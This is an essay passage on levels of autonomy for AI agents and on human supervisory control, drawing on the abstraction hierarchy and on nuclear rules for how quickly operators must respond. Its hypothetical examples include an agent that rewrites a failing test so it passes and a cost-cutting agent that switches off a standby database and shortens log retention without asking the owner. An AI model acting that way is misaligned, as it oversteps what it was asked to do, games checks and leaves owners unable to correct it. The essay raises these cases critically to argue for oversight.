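Scales for AI agents have multiplied despite this dispute. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. The last kind comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step.

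To illustrate the levels, they imagine giving the same agent the same request at each one, a report on the economic effects of generative AI:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes a document when asked.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
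- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read its activity logs and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

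Level 5 does not meet the definition of supervisory control, because the user can stop the agent but cannot adjust it. The same would be true of an operator who could shut down the reactor but not change its set point.

Feng and colleagues place two coding agents, SWE-agent and Devin, at level 4. The bug-fixing agent described above also fits there, since it interrupts the programmer mainly for permission. But the programmer can also open the same files, rewrite the agent's code and finish the job by hand, as at level 2. The agent's level therefore depends on whether we classify it by what the programmer must do or by what the programmer may do. The older scales have the same problem. According to Kaber's summary, Naikar, another contributor to the 2018 issue, complained that levels describe "who does what" and leave out "who can do what".

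The same role name can also mean different things on different scales. On a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which ranks by the agent's role, a level 2 "consultant" is an AI that takes on substantial work only when a person calls on it. At level 3 on Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. A "consultant-level agent" could therefore be one that waits for the user or one that leads.

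*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves, already uses all five levels of the scale and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

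One proposed test of an agent's level is to run it on a set of tasks with no user involvement and call it level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more help, until it passes. This test fits poorly with the proposal's own definition of the levels, because it measures how much involvement an agent needs in order to succeed, which depends on its ability as well as its design. Two agents with identical rules about when to ask could receive different levels because one is built on a weaker model and needs more help.

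### Speed, duration and goals

None of these scales includes a rate of action. Suppose one level 4 agent asks for a password twice in an afternoon and another asks for sixty approvals an hour. The second agent's user has one minute per decision and no time for anything else, but both agents are at level 4 because the number of requests does not affect an agent's level. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level, but they list it as an open question.

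The standard scale for driving automation, from the engineering society SAE, excludes some fast-acting systems. Jamieson and Skraaning note that it leaves out automatic emergency braking, although braking is part of the driving task it describes. So a car that brakes before its driver can react may still count as having no driving automation.

The scales also don't measure how long the machine works alone. Roboticists have often defined autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a long period. Feng and colleagues start from that definition but leave the length of time out of their own. Their third and fifth levels mention extended or long time horizons but give no figure. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, an agent that reports after each edit and one that reports after eight hours can both be at level 7. At one action every ten seconds, the second agent takes 2,880 actions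 before it reports any of them.

Nearly all the levels take the goal as given and describe who chooses the means. Partial exceptions are level 10 in its 1978 wording, where the computer decided whether the job should be done at all, and Morris's third level, where the person and the AI coordinate goals as equals. If the programmer's bug causes a test to fail, and the agent concludes that the test is wrong and rewrites it so that it passes, the agent has changed what counts as a fix. Yet this is still an ordinary edit at level 7 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, and the agent is still at level 4 on Feng's. A programmer who wants to decide what counts as a fix needs a separate rule, such as a ban on editing tests.

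## Which level of purpose do people keep?

A ban on editing tests lets the coding agent choose how to fix a bug but not what counts as fixed. To divide decisions this way in a larger system, we need a way to describe the levels between its purpose and its machinery. The best-known one is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, developed it for people who supervise industrial plants.

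Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, start from a control room with thousands of instruments and, when something goes wrong, hundreds of alarms, which is more than anyone can reason about at once. They argue that a plant's complexity depends on how closely one looks, since even a simple object is complicated under a microscope. A control room with one indicator for each sensor forces the operator to take the closest view all the time. They wanted a computer to combine the readings into fewer, more meaningful quantities, and they used the hierarchy to work out which ones. Rasmussen (1985), in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, argues that designers of decision aids need an explicit hierarchical description to make their displays and databases consistent.

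### Five levels of a reactor cooling system

Consider the cooling system of a large pressurized-water nuclear reactor an hour after shutdown. The chain reaction has stopped, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 40 megawatts of heat. The five levels are:

1. Functional purpose is what the system is for. Here it is to keep the fuel from overheating and to keep radioactive material inside the plant. Regulators and designers set this purpose years before anyone starts the reactor.
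2. Abstract function describes the system as flows and balances of mass, energy or information. The heat leaving the core has to match the 40 megawatts produced there, which takes about 15 kilograms of water a second if the water boils away. Physics dictates the balance, and designers decide how far it may stray.
3. Generalized function covers standard processes such as heat transfer and feedback control, whatever equipment performs them. Normally, water from the core gives up its heat in a steam generator to a separate circuit of clean water. Designers chose this arrangement and automatic systems maintain it, but operators can switch to another in an emergency.
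4. Physical function is what particular pieces of equipment do in mechanical, electrical or chemical terms. A pump pushes water into the steam generator and a valve adjusts the flow. Automatic controllers make most of the moment-to-moment choices here.
5. Physical form is the shape, material and location of the equipment. The pump may stand in a basement that can flood. Designers and maintenance crews decide such things, and the control system cannot change them.

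For a process at any level, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how it works. An operator looks up to the heat transfer in the steam generator to see why a pump is running, and down to the pump's bearings and pipes to see how it runs. If the operator's attention shifts to the heat transfer, that becomes the "what", and the heat balance becomes the "why". Rasmussen and Lind think an operator usually needs only three adjacent levels at a time. *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, a 2006 study of two energy-distribution teams, describes the same moves, down to find the cause of a malfunction and up to find what a function is for.

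Each higher level of the hierarchy removes detail but adds information about why the parts below it belong together. A parts list with two identical pumps does not show that one is a backup for the other. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a 1982 proposal by Goodstein to give operators the designers' reasons for a piece of equipment along with the usual facts about it. In an emergency, operators may have to judge whether they can safely bypass an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action, and they can't judge that well without knowing what it protects.

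Each level of the hierarchy sets requirements for the level below it, and faults spread upward from the lower levels. If a bearing seizes, the pump stops, the steam generator dries out, the heat balance fails and eventually the fuel overheats.

If every pump supplying the steam generators fails, the operators can still cool the core by a method called feed and bleed. They pump cold water into the core's own circuit and release hot water through a relief valve, which restores the heat balance and protects the fuel. The released water is radioactive, but it stays inside the containment building, so the plant still satisfies both parts of its stated purpose. The building may need a long and expensive cleanup.

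If an automatic system switched to feed and bleed early because it rated the chance of restarting the normal pumps as low, it would be deciding how much contamination to accept to make the core safer. Waiting is also a decision, since the core may be damaged if the switch comes too late. The top-level purpose is worded the same in both cases, but a choice at the third level determines what "safe" means in each.

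### Parts, purposes and speed

The abstraction hierarchy is easy to confuse with aggregation, Rasmussen and Lind's term for breaking a plant down into subsystems, equipment, components and finally nuts and bolts. The two are independent in principle. For example, a site map describes the whole plant by its physical form, and "keeps the joint from leaking" describes a single bolt by its purpose. In practice they tend to go together, because people think about a whole plant in terms of what it produces and about a pump in terms of its parts.

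The difference matters when someone reviews an agent's plan. A plan with the steps "database, servers, storage" divides the job into parts, and a user could approve all three without learning that the agent intends to give up a backup.

The abstraction hierarchy is not ordered by speed either. *Hierarchies in Production Management and Control* (Libosvar, 1988) reviews work by Mesarovic and colleagues, who distinguished hierarchies of description, of decisions and of organization. In the last two, higher units handle slower aspects of the system and act less often. Hierarchies of description have no such rule, and *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1982) includes the abstraction hierarchy among them. At full power, a reactor's heat balance can fail within seconds of a pump stopping, while a pipe wall, at the bottom of the hierarchy, may take thirty years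 to corrode.

High levels are slow when people make decisions about them at long intervals. Libosvar describes a four-layer controller by Eckman and Lefkowitz that works this way. The lowest layer holds the plant at an operating point, the second calculates the best operating point, and the third periodically refits the model used in that calculation to the plant's recent behavior. People enter at the top layer, where they can change the model's structure or the criteria for a good result. Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, allows layers to differ in either function or time horizon, so a layer with a more important function does not necessarily have more time.

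Libosvar also reviews a scheme by Forestier and Varaiya in which the supervisor chooses a new strategy only when the process reaches one of a set of boundary states. This makes the supervisor slower than the process, but how much slower depends on how often the process reaches a boundary. A supervisor who has time to think when this happens once a day is back in a fast loop if it starts happening every ten seconds, even though the supervisor's place in the hierarchy hasn't changed.

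People at a power plant can usually take their time over the upper levels of purpose because designers made most of the choices before the plant opened. An AI agent can make comparable choices in minutes.

### An agent that cuts costs

Suppose an online shop pays $10,000 a month to run its website, and the owner asks an AI agent to cut the bill by 30% without making the site worse. The agent can change anything in the shop's cloud account. The five levels might look like this:

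| Level | In the web service | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Sell goods online for 30% less, with the site no worse | The owner |
| Abstract function | Flows of requests, data and money, with enough capacity to meet demand | The agent chooses what to measure and how much spare capacity to keep |
| Generalized function | Storage, logging, backup, switching to a standby | The agent, unless the owner has ruled something out |
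| Physical function | What particular servers and programs do | The agent |
| Physical form | Which machines, in which data centers | The agent chooses from what the cloud company offers |

The hierarchy fits the web shop less closely than it fits the reactor. A "server" may be a program that shares a machine with fifty others, so the boundary between the bottom two levels is partly a matter of taste. Lind later found similar problems in power plants. In *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003), he argued that the levels and the relations between them are vaguely defined, and that modelers should stop assuming a fixed number of levels. He added that clearer definitions would reduce the range of systems the hierarchy could describe. For the web shop, the relation between "why" and "how" is more useful than having exactly five levels.

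The agent finds two ways to save $3,000 a month. It can rewrite some slow database queries so the site needs fewer servers. Or it can switch off the standby copy of the database, which saves $2,000, and keep activity logs for 7 days instead of 90, which saves another $1,000. The second plan is quicker to carry out, and on an ordinary day customers would notice no difference between the two.

The difference appears when the main database fails. A standby brings the site back in a minute, but without one the agent has to restore a backup, which takes six hours. If the shop earns $5,000 an hour, that outage loses $30,000. At one failure every two years, the average loss is $1,250 a month, which is less than the $2,000 saved, so the owner might accept the risk. But if the owner has promised a business partner that the site will always recover within an hour, the average loss isn't enough to decide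 the question. By choosing the second plan without asking, the agent has decided that "no worse" applies only to ordinary days.

Sheridan and Hennessy point out that one means can serve several goals and one goal can have several means. The shop's programmers use the logs to find bugs and rarely need more than a week of them, but its fraud investigator uses the same logs to trace payments from two months ago. If nobody recorded the investigator's use, the long retention period will look wasteful to an agent that inspects the system from the bottom up. The agent could also mistake the standby database for waste, because it sits idle almost all the time.

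At the reactor, people settled most of the first three levels and the fifth in advance, leaving automatic controllers to work mainly at the fourth. The shop's owner has set only the first. The agent has taken over planning that designers and supervisors used to do, and its choices at the second and third levels affect what the owner gets.

### Who has to be able to set subgoals?

Switching off the standby database is a subgoal that the agent set for itself. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded in 1984 that supervisory control systems "can never be completely closed" because the person must be able to set subgoals too. A completely closed system would run from its initial goal to its final action without letting a person add or change goals along the way.

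Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because a machine that nobody can give new instructions is fully automatic and has no supervisor. The workshop report also gives a more substantial argument. To calculate the best way to control a process, formal control theory needs equations for the process, a formula for scoring the results and a list of the available means. Sheridan and Hennessy doubt that designers will ever have the first two in full. Nobody completely understands a real process, and each person usually has a different scoring formula, which can be expressed only in vague language. Situations will therefore arise that the original instructions do not cover, and someone will have to decide what to aim for next.

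It doesn't follow that this someone must be a person, because AI agents now routinely set subgoals from vague requests, which the machines of 1984 could not do. The argument does support the narrower claim that the owner needs a way to correct the agent, because the owner's wishes are the standard when the two disagree about what "no worse" means. Better planning would help the agent guess those wishes, but the owner would still decide whether the guess was right.

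The 1984 conclusion also requires only that people be able to set a subgoal when they need to, not that they set every one. Sheridan and Hennessy ask designers to let the supervisor get information and exercise control "at any level in the system", even though the events that will make this necessary aren't known beforehand. An agent that chose nearly all its own subgoals could meet this standard if its user could inspect and replace any of them.

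### Is the top level enough?

It would be convenient if people could keep the purpose and leave everything else to the machine, much as managers delegate to their staff. Delegating this way helps because people can consider only a few things at once in an unfamiliar situation, so they have to think at a level with fewer items. Skilled people also delegate to their own habits. Rasmussen and Lind remark that a single decision to go home for dinner may be enough to get a person there by car, as long as nothing disturbs the drive.

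Hawley and colleagues describe a similar shift in air defense. Crews once handled targets individually or in sequence, but with automation they manage a pool of resources against a whole attack. Following Hopkin, Hawley and colleagues call this a move from a tactical to a strategic role. When missiles approach too fast for people to handle each one, defense may be impossible without delegating to machines.

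Sheridan and Hennessy also conjecture that the more levels a command passes through, and the wider its effects, the greater the chance of losing control through an inappropriate action, unless subordinates interpret the command in light of local conditions. For example, a good bookkeeper told to cut costs by 30% is unlikely to cancel the fire insurance without asking, even if nobody has mentioned insurance.

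Delegation is less simple than that example suggests. The bookkeeper knows what insurance is for, expects to be blamed after a fire, and works slowly enough for the employer to hear about the plan over lunch. Companies also set spending limits, require second signatures and hire auditors, because human staff, too, meet cost targets by postponing maintenance that nobody will miss until later. Employers keep quite a few of these lower-level controls, so successful delegation to people does not show that a statement of purpose is enough.

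Purposes need those controls partly because they are vague. The owner of the shop did not mention recovery time or fraud, and could not have listed everything that "no worse" includes. Rasmussen and Lind describe a related problem in design. Each time designers choose the means for a function, they have to check the side effects on the level above, because real equipment can behave in ways nobody wanted. They then add control loops to prevent the unwanted behavior. A person who states the purpose once and never looks at the chosen means skips this check.

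Another reason to look below the purpose is that faults usually start at the bottom of the hierarchy, and the first warnings appear there. The Patriot attacked friendly forces because radar tracks were misclassified, although the crews had the right purpose throughout. A supervisor who watched only whether the system was achieving its purpose would not have learned of such an error until the missile hit.

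This doesn't mean that people should go back to watching every instrument. Rasmussen and Lind describe how operators who have to do that pick a few convenient readings and treat them as signs of the plant's condition. This works well until a fault breaks the usual link between the reading and the condition. They proposed linked displays that the operator could move between, with a few for the upper levels and many for the lower ones. Sensors would detect trouble at the bottom, but the operator would begin at the top by asking whether production or safety was at risk and whether to shut the plant down. The operator would then look for other equipment that could take over, and only after that turn to the broken part.

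The order seems sensible, since the most urgent decisions come first. The evidence for it is modest. Rasmussen and Lind drew on operators' spoken accounts of their reasoning and on reports of human error. They acknowledged that the spoken accounts revealed little about the underlying mental processes. In 1982 they were still planning the experiments on how operators and computers could diagnose faults together.

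In the web shop, the owner could reasonably keep control of the purpose and of any choice that sacrifices one goal for another. Most of those choices arise at the level of generalized functions. The agent might run 400 commands for its plan but weaken or remove only three functions, such as the standby, the older logs and some spare capacity. The owner can read a list of three, and users also seem readier to reject a plan than a single action. The list depends on the agent knowing what each function is for, so it would help to show it to the fraud investigator too. The owner also needs some checks at the lowest level, such as a weekly test that the backup can restore the database.

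The division may have to change during a job. Rasmussen and Lind doubt that designers can allocate decisions once and for all in a complex emergency, and they suggest that the person and the computer work on the problem in parallel. An expert troubleshooter starts with familiar symptoms and turns to a systematic search if the symptoms look unreliable. Rasmussen and Lind recommend the opposite order for a computer, which should search systematically and then ask the operator for anything it lacks, such as where a crew has recently made repairs. If the shop's website slows down the evening after the cuts, the agent can trace every request through the system faster than the owner, but the owner may be the only one who knows that the shop's first television advertisement ran at eight o'clock.

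## When do nuclear regulators count on an operator to act in time?

Operators need time to choose between restarting the normal pumps and switching to feed and bleed, and the plant's designers have to work out in advance whether they will have it. To get a license, the designers analyze a list of faults, called design-basis events, and show that the plant would stay within safe limits in each one. If they rely on a person to start a pump or open a valve, they "credit" that action in the analysis. Regulators accept this only if the operators would have enough time to do it reliably. Otherwise the designers must automate the action or change the plant so that nobody has to act so soon.

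Operators may also take many actions that no safety analysis credits. In *Safety Related Operator Action*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory at the end of the 1970s, Bott and Haas divide operator actions into three kinds. Required actions keep the plant within its design limits, optional ones improve on the acceptable minimum, and unplanned ones respond to something the designers did not foresee. Only required actions need credit, and Bott and Haas found very few of them in the safety reports of the time because designers had already automated most of the early response.

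### From ten minutes to a method

In the early 1970s, American designers often assumed that nobody would have to act in the first ten minutes of an accident. Engineers called this the "ten-minute rule", although according to Bott and Haas it had no written statement or basis. In 1973 a group at the American Nuclear Society (ANS) began to write a standard, and its first draft kept the ten-minute margin. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, voted against the draft in 1974. It wanted more automation and suggested margins as long as an hour.

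A 1976 draft proposed allowing operators ten minutes to respond to the mildest and most frequent class of events, and twenty minutes for the two rarer and more severe classes. According to Krois and Haas (1985) in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, the extra time was meant to let operators get over the shock of a rare, severe event so they could act reliably.

In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, listed the missing time criterion as safety issue B-17. One concern was the response to a large pipe break. Emergency pumps inject water from a storage tank, and before the tank empties, the pumps must switch to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building. At some plants operators made this switch by hand, and they had less time to do it after a larger break.

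According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff assumed in 1982 that an automatic control would fail once in 10,000 demands, and that a trained operator would fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. They still estimated that more automation would remove only about 3% of the plants' total risk, because operators had few early actions left to automate. The added automation would cost $72 million. The staff also warned that a more detailed analysis could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction, so the estimate was weak evidence against automation.

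The standard finally came out as ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), usually called ANS-58.8. It set time tests for each proposed action. If an action failed them, the designer had to provide automatic protection or redesign the system. By 1991 the group was checking these tests against new industry data, and according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the NRC hoped to use the revised standard to resolve B-17. The revision, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), kept the basic approach. A plant's design must still provide minimum intervals before an analysis can credit an operator with acting.

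In 2000, after 22 years, the NRC closed B-17 without any new requirement. It concluded that other changes had dealt with the problem, including better training, simulators that matched each plant, and emergency procedures based on symptoms, which operators can follow without first identifying the accident. The NRC had still not set a general time below which a plant must act by itself.

The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions that have a time limit. The emphasis has moved from minimum times built into the original design to evidence about particular actions, which the plant's owner must keep up to date.

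A case at Salem Unit 2, in New Jersey, suggests why the evidence matters. The approved procedure for switching the pumps to the containment water combined automatic valve movements with more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the owner introduced a new procedure that gave the operators less time, a total of 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that the owner had too little evidence that crews could act within that time. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the hardest case, in which a particular valve failed to close. The analysis also left out the time crews would lose to their own mistakes.

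### Thirty minutes in Britain and elsewhere

Under the principles in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), safety systems should start automatically in any fast-acting fault. The plant should not depend on a person for about 30 minutes after the control room gets an indication that a safety system is needed. ONR expects new plants to meet these principles as far as is reasonably practicable. The owner of an existing plant that doesn't meet them has to show why automation isn't practicable and why the operators can be relied on.

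During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and they may try to restore one that fails. But they should not be able to switch off or turn down a safety system that is working correctly while its protection signal is still active. The obvious reason is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where emergency cooling started automatically and operators cut it back within minutes because they had misread how much water was in the reactor.

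ONR allows shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, has few possible faults to consider and always responds by stopping the crane. It would be unreasonable to give no credit for that action in the first 30 minutes. Operators in a power reactor's control room, by contrast, may face hundreds of alarms with many possible causes.

The figure of 30 minutes is common internationally, with some differences in how regulators apply it:

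- The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), whose members include the French and German regulators, also uses 30 minutes but counts from the fault itself. If the first alarm comes ten minutes after the fault, ONR's period ends ten minutes later than WENRA's. WENRA allows a design to require earlier actions if the owner justifies them and crews regularly practice them on a full simulator.
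- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant, but as examples of a cautious assumption that the designer must still justify.
- Germany's technical standard for reactor protection systems uses 30 minutes. The guidelines that French and German experts wrote for the European Pressurized Reactor have the same pair of figures as the IAEA.

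ONR doesn't treat the 60-minute figure as a rule and warns that it may be too short. If control room staff take 30 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 to brief a worker, who then takes 10 to reach the valve, the worker has only 15 minutes left to put on protective equipment and turn a stiff handwheel.

Some newer reactors have a far longer grace period, which is the time a plant can stay safe without human action. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool the core for 72 hours after a design-basis accident with no operator action and no outside power. A few valves open automatically, and cooling then relies mostly on gravity, evaporation and natural circulation. After three days, the staff have to refill a water tank above the reactor. The 72 hours are 144 times as long as the 30-minute period, and long enough to bring in people and equipment from outside.

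### Comparing time available with time required

The calculation starts with the time to harm, which is how long after a fault serious damage occurs if nobody intervenes. As Krois and Haas describe it, the designer subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the delay before the equipment takes effect to get the time available to the operators. The designer then compares this with the time required, which is how long the operators need to notice the fault, understand it, decide on a response and carry it out.

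An hour after shutdown, the reactor from the cooling example still boils away about 15 kilograms of water a second. If the pump that feeds its steam generators fails at that point, a backup pump would start automatically in most plants, but a designer might want to leave this to the operators. The steam generators hold 46 tonnes of usable water, which lasts about 51 minutes, and the designer treats running dry as the harm to avoid. The alarm sounds after one minute, and the backup pump needs five minutes to deliver enough water once started, so the operators have 45 minutes to start it.

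The designer breaks the operators' job into steps and estimates each one:

1. **Alarm:** they notice it and put down what they were doing (2 minutes).
2. **Diagnosis:** they establish that the pump has failed and that the alarm isn't false (8 minutes).
3. **Decision:** they find the right procedure and agree on what to do (5 minutes).
4. **Execution:** they open the valves, start the backup pump and check the flow (6 minutes).

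The time required is 21 of the 45 minutes available, which leaves 24. Some of that has to be a margin for mistakes. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), which guides staff who review such claims, accepts a margin equal to the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. If the worst error is opening the wrong valve, and the crew would need 9 minutes to notice and correct it, the total is 30 minutes, well within the 45.

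Under ONR's method, the designer still estimates the time for the first three steps, 15 minutes here, but normally can't credit any action until 30 minutes after the alarm. Adding 6 minutes for execution gives 36 minutes, so the design passes this test too. The 30 minutes are a minimum, so if the first three steps needed 40 minutes, the designer would have to use 40.

The two methods can disagree. With smaller steam generators that hold only 37 tonnes, the results would be:

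| | 46 tonnes | 37 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the water runs out | 51 min | 41 min |
| Time available to the operators | 45 min | 35 min |
| Time required, with a margin for one error (NRC) | 30 min | 30 min |
| Earliest credited completion (ONR) | 36 min | 36 min |

The smaller design passes the NRC's comparison but falls a minute short in the British one. The designer could automate the backup pump or add about a tonne of water, which would slow the fault enough to give the operators the missing minute.

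In the United States, the NRC also considers more than whether the time available exceeds the time required. It looks more closely at any action with a margin of less than 30 minutes, which includes both versions of this one, and expects at least two methods of checking the estimate. The ANS-58.8 standard, as quoted in the NRC's 1997 notice, allows a safety-related manual action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant past its design requirements.

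### Testing the times on crews

An estimate such as 21 minutes depends on the judgment of the people who make it. Designers interview operators, consult panels of experts, walk through the steps at a mock-up or build a computer model of the crew. The NRC warns that expert judgment can be biased and wants a separate group to check the results. The final test takes place in a real-time simulator that copies the plant's control room. At an existing plant, every operating crew takes part, and the test conditions should include minimum staffing.

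The crews' average time must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's own time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Suppose that five crews start the backup pump in 16, 18, 19, 20 and 27 minutes. Their average is 20 minutes, within the estimate of 21. The slowest crew's time plus the 9-minute margin is 36 minutes, so every crew passes with the larger steam generators, but the slowest fails with the smaller ones, which allow only 35 minutes. The designer would then have to change the plan, and the NRC's guidance is to consider automation if no manual version works. Once the plant is running, the owner has to keep checking that new equipment, procedures or training haven't made the crews slower.

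The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to actions during fires, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. If a crew succeeds in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible but too unreliable to count on. An action is reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions. The guide calls for extra time to cover conditions missing from a rehearsal, such as locked doors, smoke, noise and breathing masks that some people find hard to work in.

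Operators seem to respond more slowly in real emergencies than in simulated ones. In *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982) compared how long operators took to make their first correct manual action in each. Experienced operators were generally faster in the simulator, and their times varied less. Overall, response times varied widely, and on average the 95th percentile was five times the median. If the median for some event were 10 minutes, one response in twenty would take more than 50, longer than the operators have in the backup-pump example. Beare and colleagues thought the simulated events lacked the variety of circumstances in which real ones occur. A crew in training also expects something to go wrong, unlike one on a routine shift.

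### Where does the half hour come from?

ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Such an analysis would give a different answer for each event and plant. The principle rests on the broader premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, surrounded by alarms and not yet sure what has happened. It is meant to make designers provide safety systems large enough to work unaided through that period. The premise is plausible, but it would support 20 or 40 minutes about as well as 30.

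The early American figures had no better basis. The 1976 drafting group acknowledged that it could not justify its values with the available data. Bott and Haas had too little evidence to judge the ten- and twenty-minute figures, but thought it did not support much longer times, such as the hour the Atomic Energy Commission had suggested. They also asked operators to estimate their own response times. On average, the operators estimated that half of them would respond to an automatic start of the emergency cooling within 34 seconds and 90% within 75 seconds. Records of real events showed longer times, so the operators were somewhat overconfident.

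A simulator study then tested the draft on 24 groups of operators. According to *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* (1982), they generally responded within the draft's limits. The draft gave some events twice as long as others because of their severity, but the groups' response times had no systematic relation to severity. Limited data also showed that the groups left out more than 5% of the steps they should have taken. A crew can make its first correct move within a minute and still miss a later step, which is one reason to leave time for recovery.

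ONR accepts that owners of some plants other than power reactors, where faults are few and easy to recognize, may see little value in the 30 minutes. Some critics think that regulators count on people too readily. Many US plants rely on staff to go out and operate equipment by hand during a fire, instead of on the measures the rules call for, such as a wall that can withstand three hours of burning. When the NRC proposed in 2005 to make this easier, a campaign group objected in *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* that plants could then substitute human actions for physical protection that engineers had designed and tested. The NRC withdrew the proposal the next year and continued to consider exemptions for such actions individually.

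I think the weak evidence for exactly 30 minutes does less damage than it first appears to.

Under ONR's principle, the regulator first sets a cautious time for operators to respond, and the designers must then automate whatever has to happen sooner or slow the fault down. Nobody has to predict how quickly a particular crew will think. If the set time is somewhat too long, the plant costs more than it needed to. The analysis of each fault should reveal whether the time is too short for that fault, because the designer still has to show that the operators can complete their steps in the time available.

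The method depends much more heavily on knowing the time to harm. Engineers can calculate how fast water boils away, and they can list the design-basis events because a reactor's equipment stays largely the same from day to day. The method is less helpful for events outside that list. ONR does not apply the 30 minutes to severe accidents, which are beyond the design basis, and it advises considerable caution about any claim that operators would act early in one, since they will have experienced such conditions only in exercises. The web shop's agent is harder to plan for than the reactor because it can change the equipment as it works. After the agent switched off the standby database, a failure of the main one would cause a six-hour outage instead of a one-minute outage, so a response time the owner had calculated the day before would no longer be right.

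## Can people who mostly watch catch a problem and act?

The time analysis for a nuclear plant assumes that operators notice the alarm, know the plant and can still run it by hand. Automation weakens all three abilities. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. These include taking over in the rare, hard situations that the automation can't handle. Because the automation does the easy work, the operator no longer gets the practice that would prepare her for those situations.

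Suppose that when the steam valve stuck, the reactor operator had to hold the temperature by hand until the maintenance crew arrived. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and set it swinging. The timing this requires deteriorates without use, so a former expert who has only watched for two years may control the reactor like a beginner. She may also misread a swinging temperature, which could come from either a second fault or her own clumsy correction. Because something had already gone wrong, she would need more skill than on an ordinary day.

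The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often. She also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build that picture. Someone who has to take over within a minute starts without it. In 1983, some people were also concerned that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of supervisors would never have a chance to learn.

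### The trouble with watching

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails.

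*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 whose crew tried to take off from Detroit in 1987 with the wing flaps and slats in the wrong position. The warning system that should have alerted them did not work, and the crash killed all but one of the people on board.

A good controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated with the rudder. The pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and monitor for unusual movements in the variables they control.

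Some supervisors also have to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge thought this was the more serious problem and called it "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the supervisor has no sound basis for doing that either.

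*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument, with few measurements of its own. Three decades later, a review titled *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Handing back the task

Kaber and Endsley measured what happens when automation stops. Thirty university students watched colored boxes move toward the center of a screen at different speeds and had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many boxes to clear them all, so the students needed a strategy. They worked with the ten levels of automation on Endsley and Kaber's scale. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times at random moments, and each time the student had to do everything by hand for one minute.

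The students recovered more slowly, and dealt with fewer boxes by hand, when they had been working at levels of automation that let them line up boxes in advance for the computer. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and lost track of the present ones. But while the automation worked, students benefited most from handing over this same task of carrying out the chosen actions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports the same trade-off.

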